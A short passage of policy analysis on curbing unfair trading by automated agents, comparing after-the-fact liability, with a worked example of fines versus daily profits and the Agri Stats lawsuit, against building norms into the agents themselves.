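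The case for liability depends most on how quickly unfair trading is detected. American authorities sued Agri Stats, a company that shares data among meat processors, in September 2023, and the court set a trial date in May 2026. An unfair trading tactic that earned £10,000 a day would bring in £6.3 million over two and a half years, or about 630 trading days. A £1 million fine at the end would not deter it. If the firm's own monitoring caught the tactic within a week, the same fine would be twenty times the profit. The second position is therefore much stronger if regulators can see trading records quickly, or if they make firms repay everything they earned from the tactic.

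The case for building norms into the agent depends on whether they survive competition. They are most likely to survive if they cost little, if customers can see them, or if the law eventually makes rivals follow them too. A norm that costs two points a year, and that customers can't see and rivals don't share, will probably last only while the owner is willing to pay for it.
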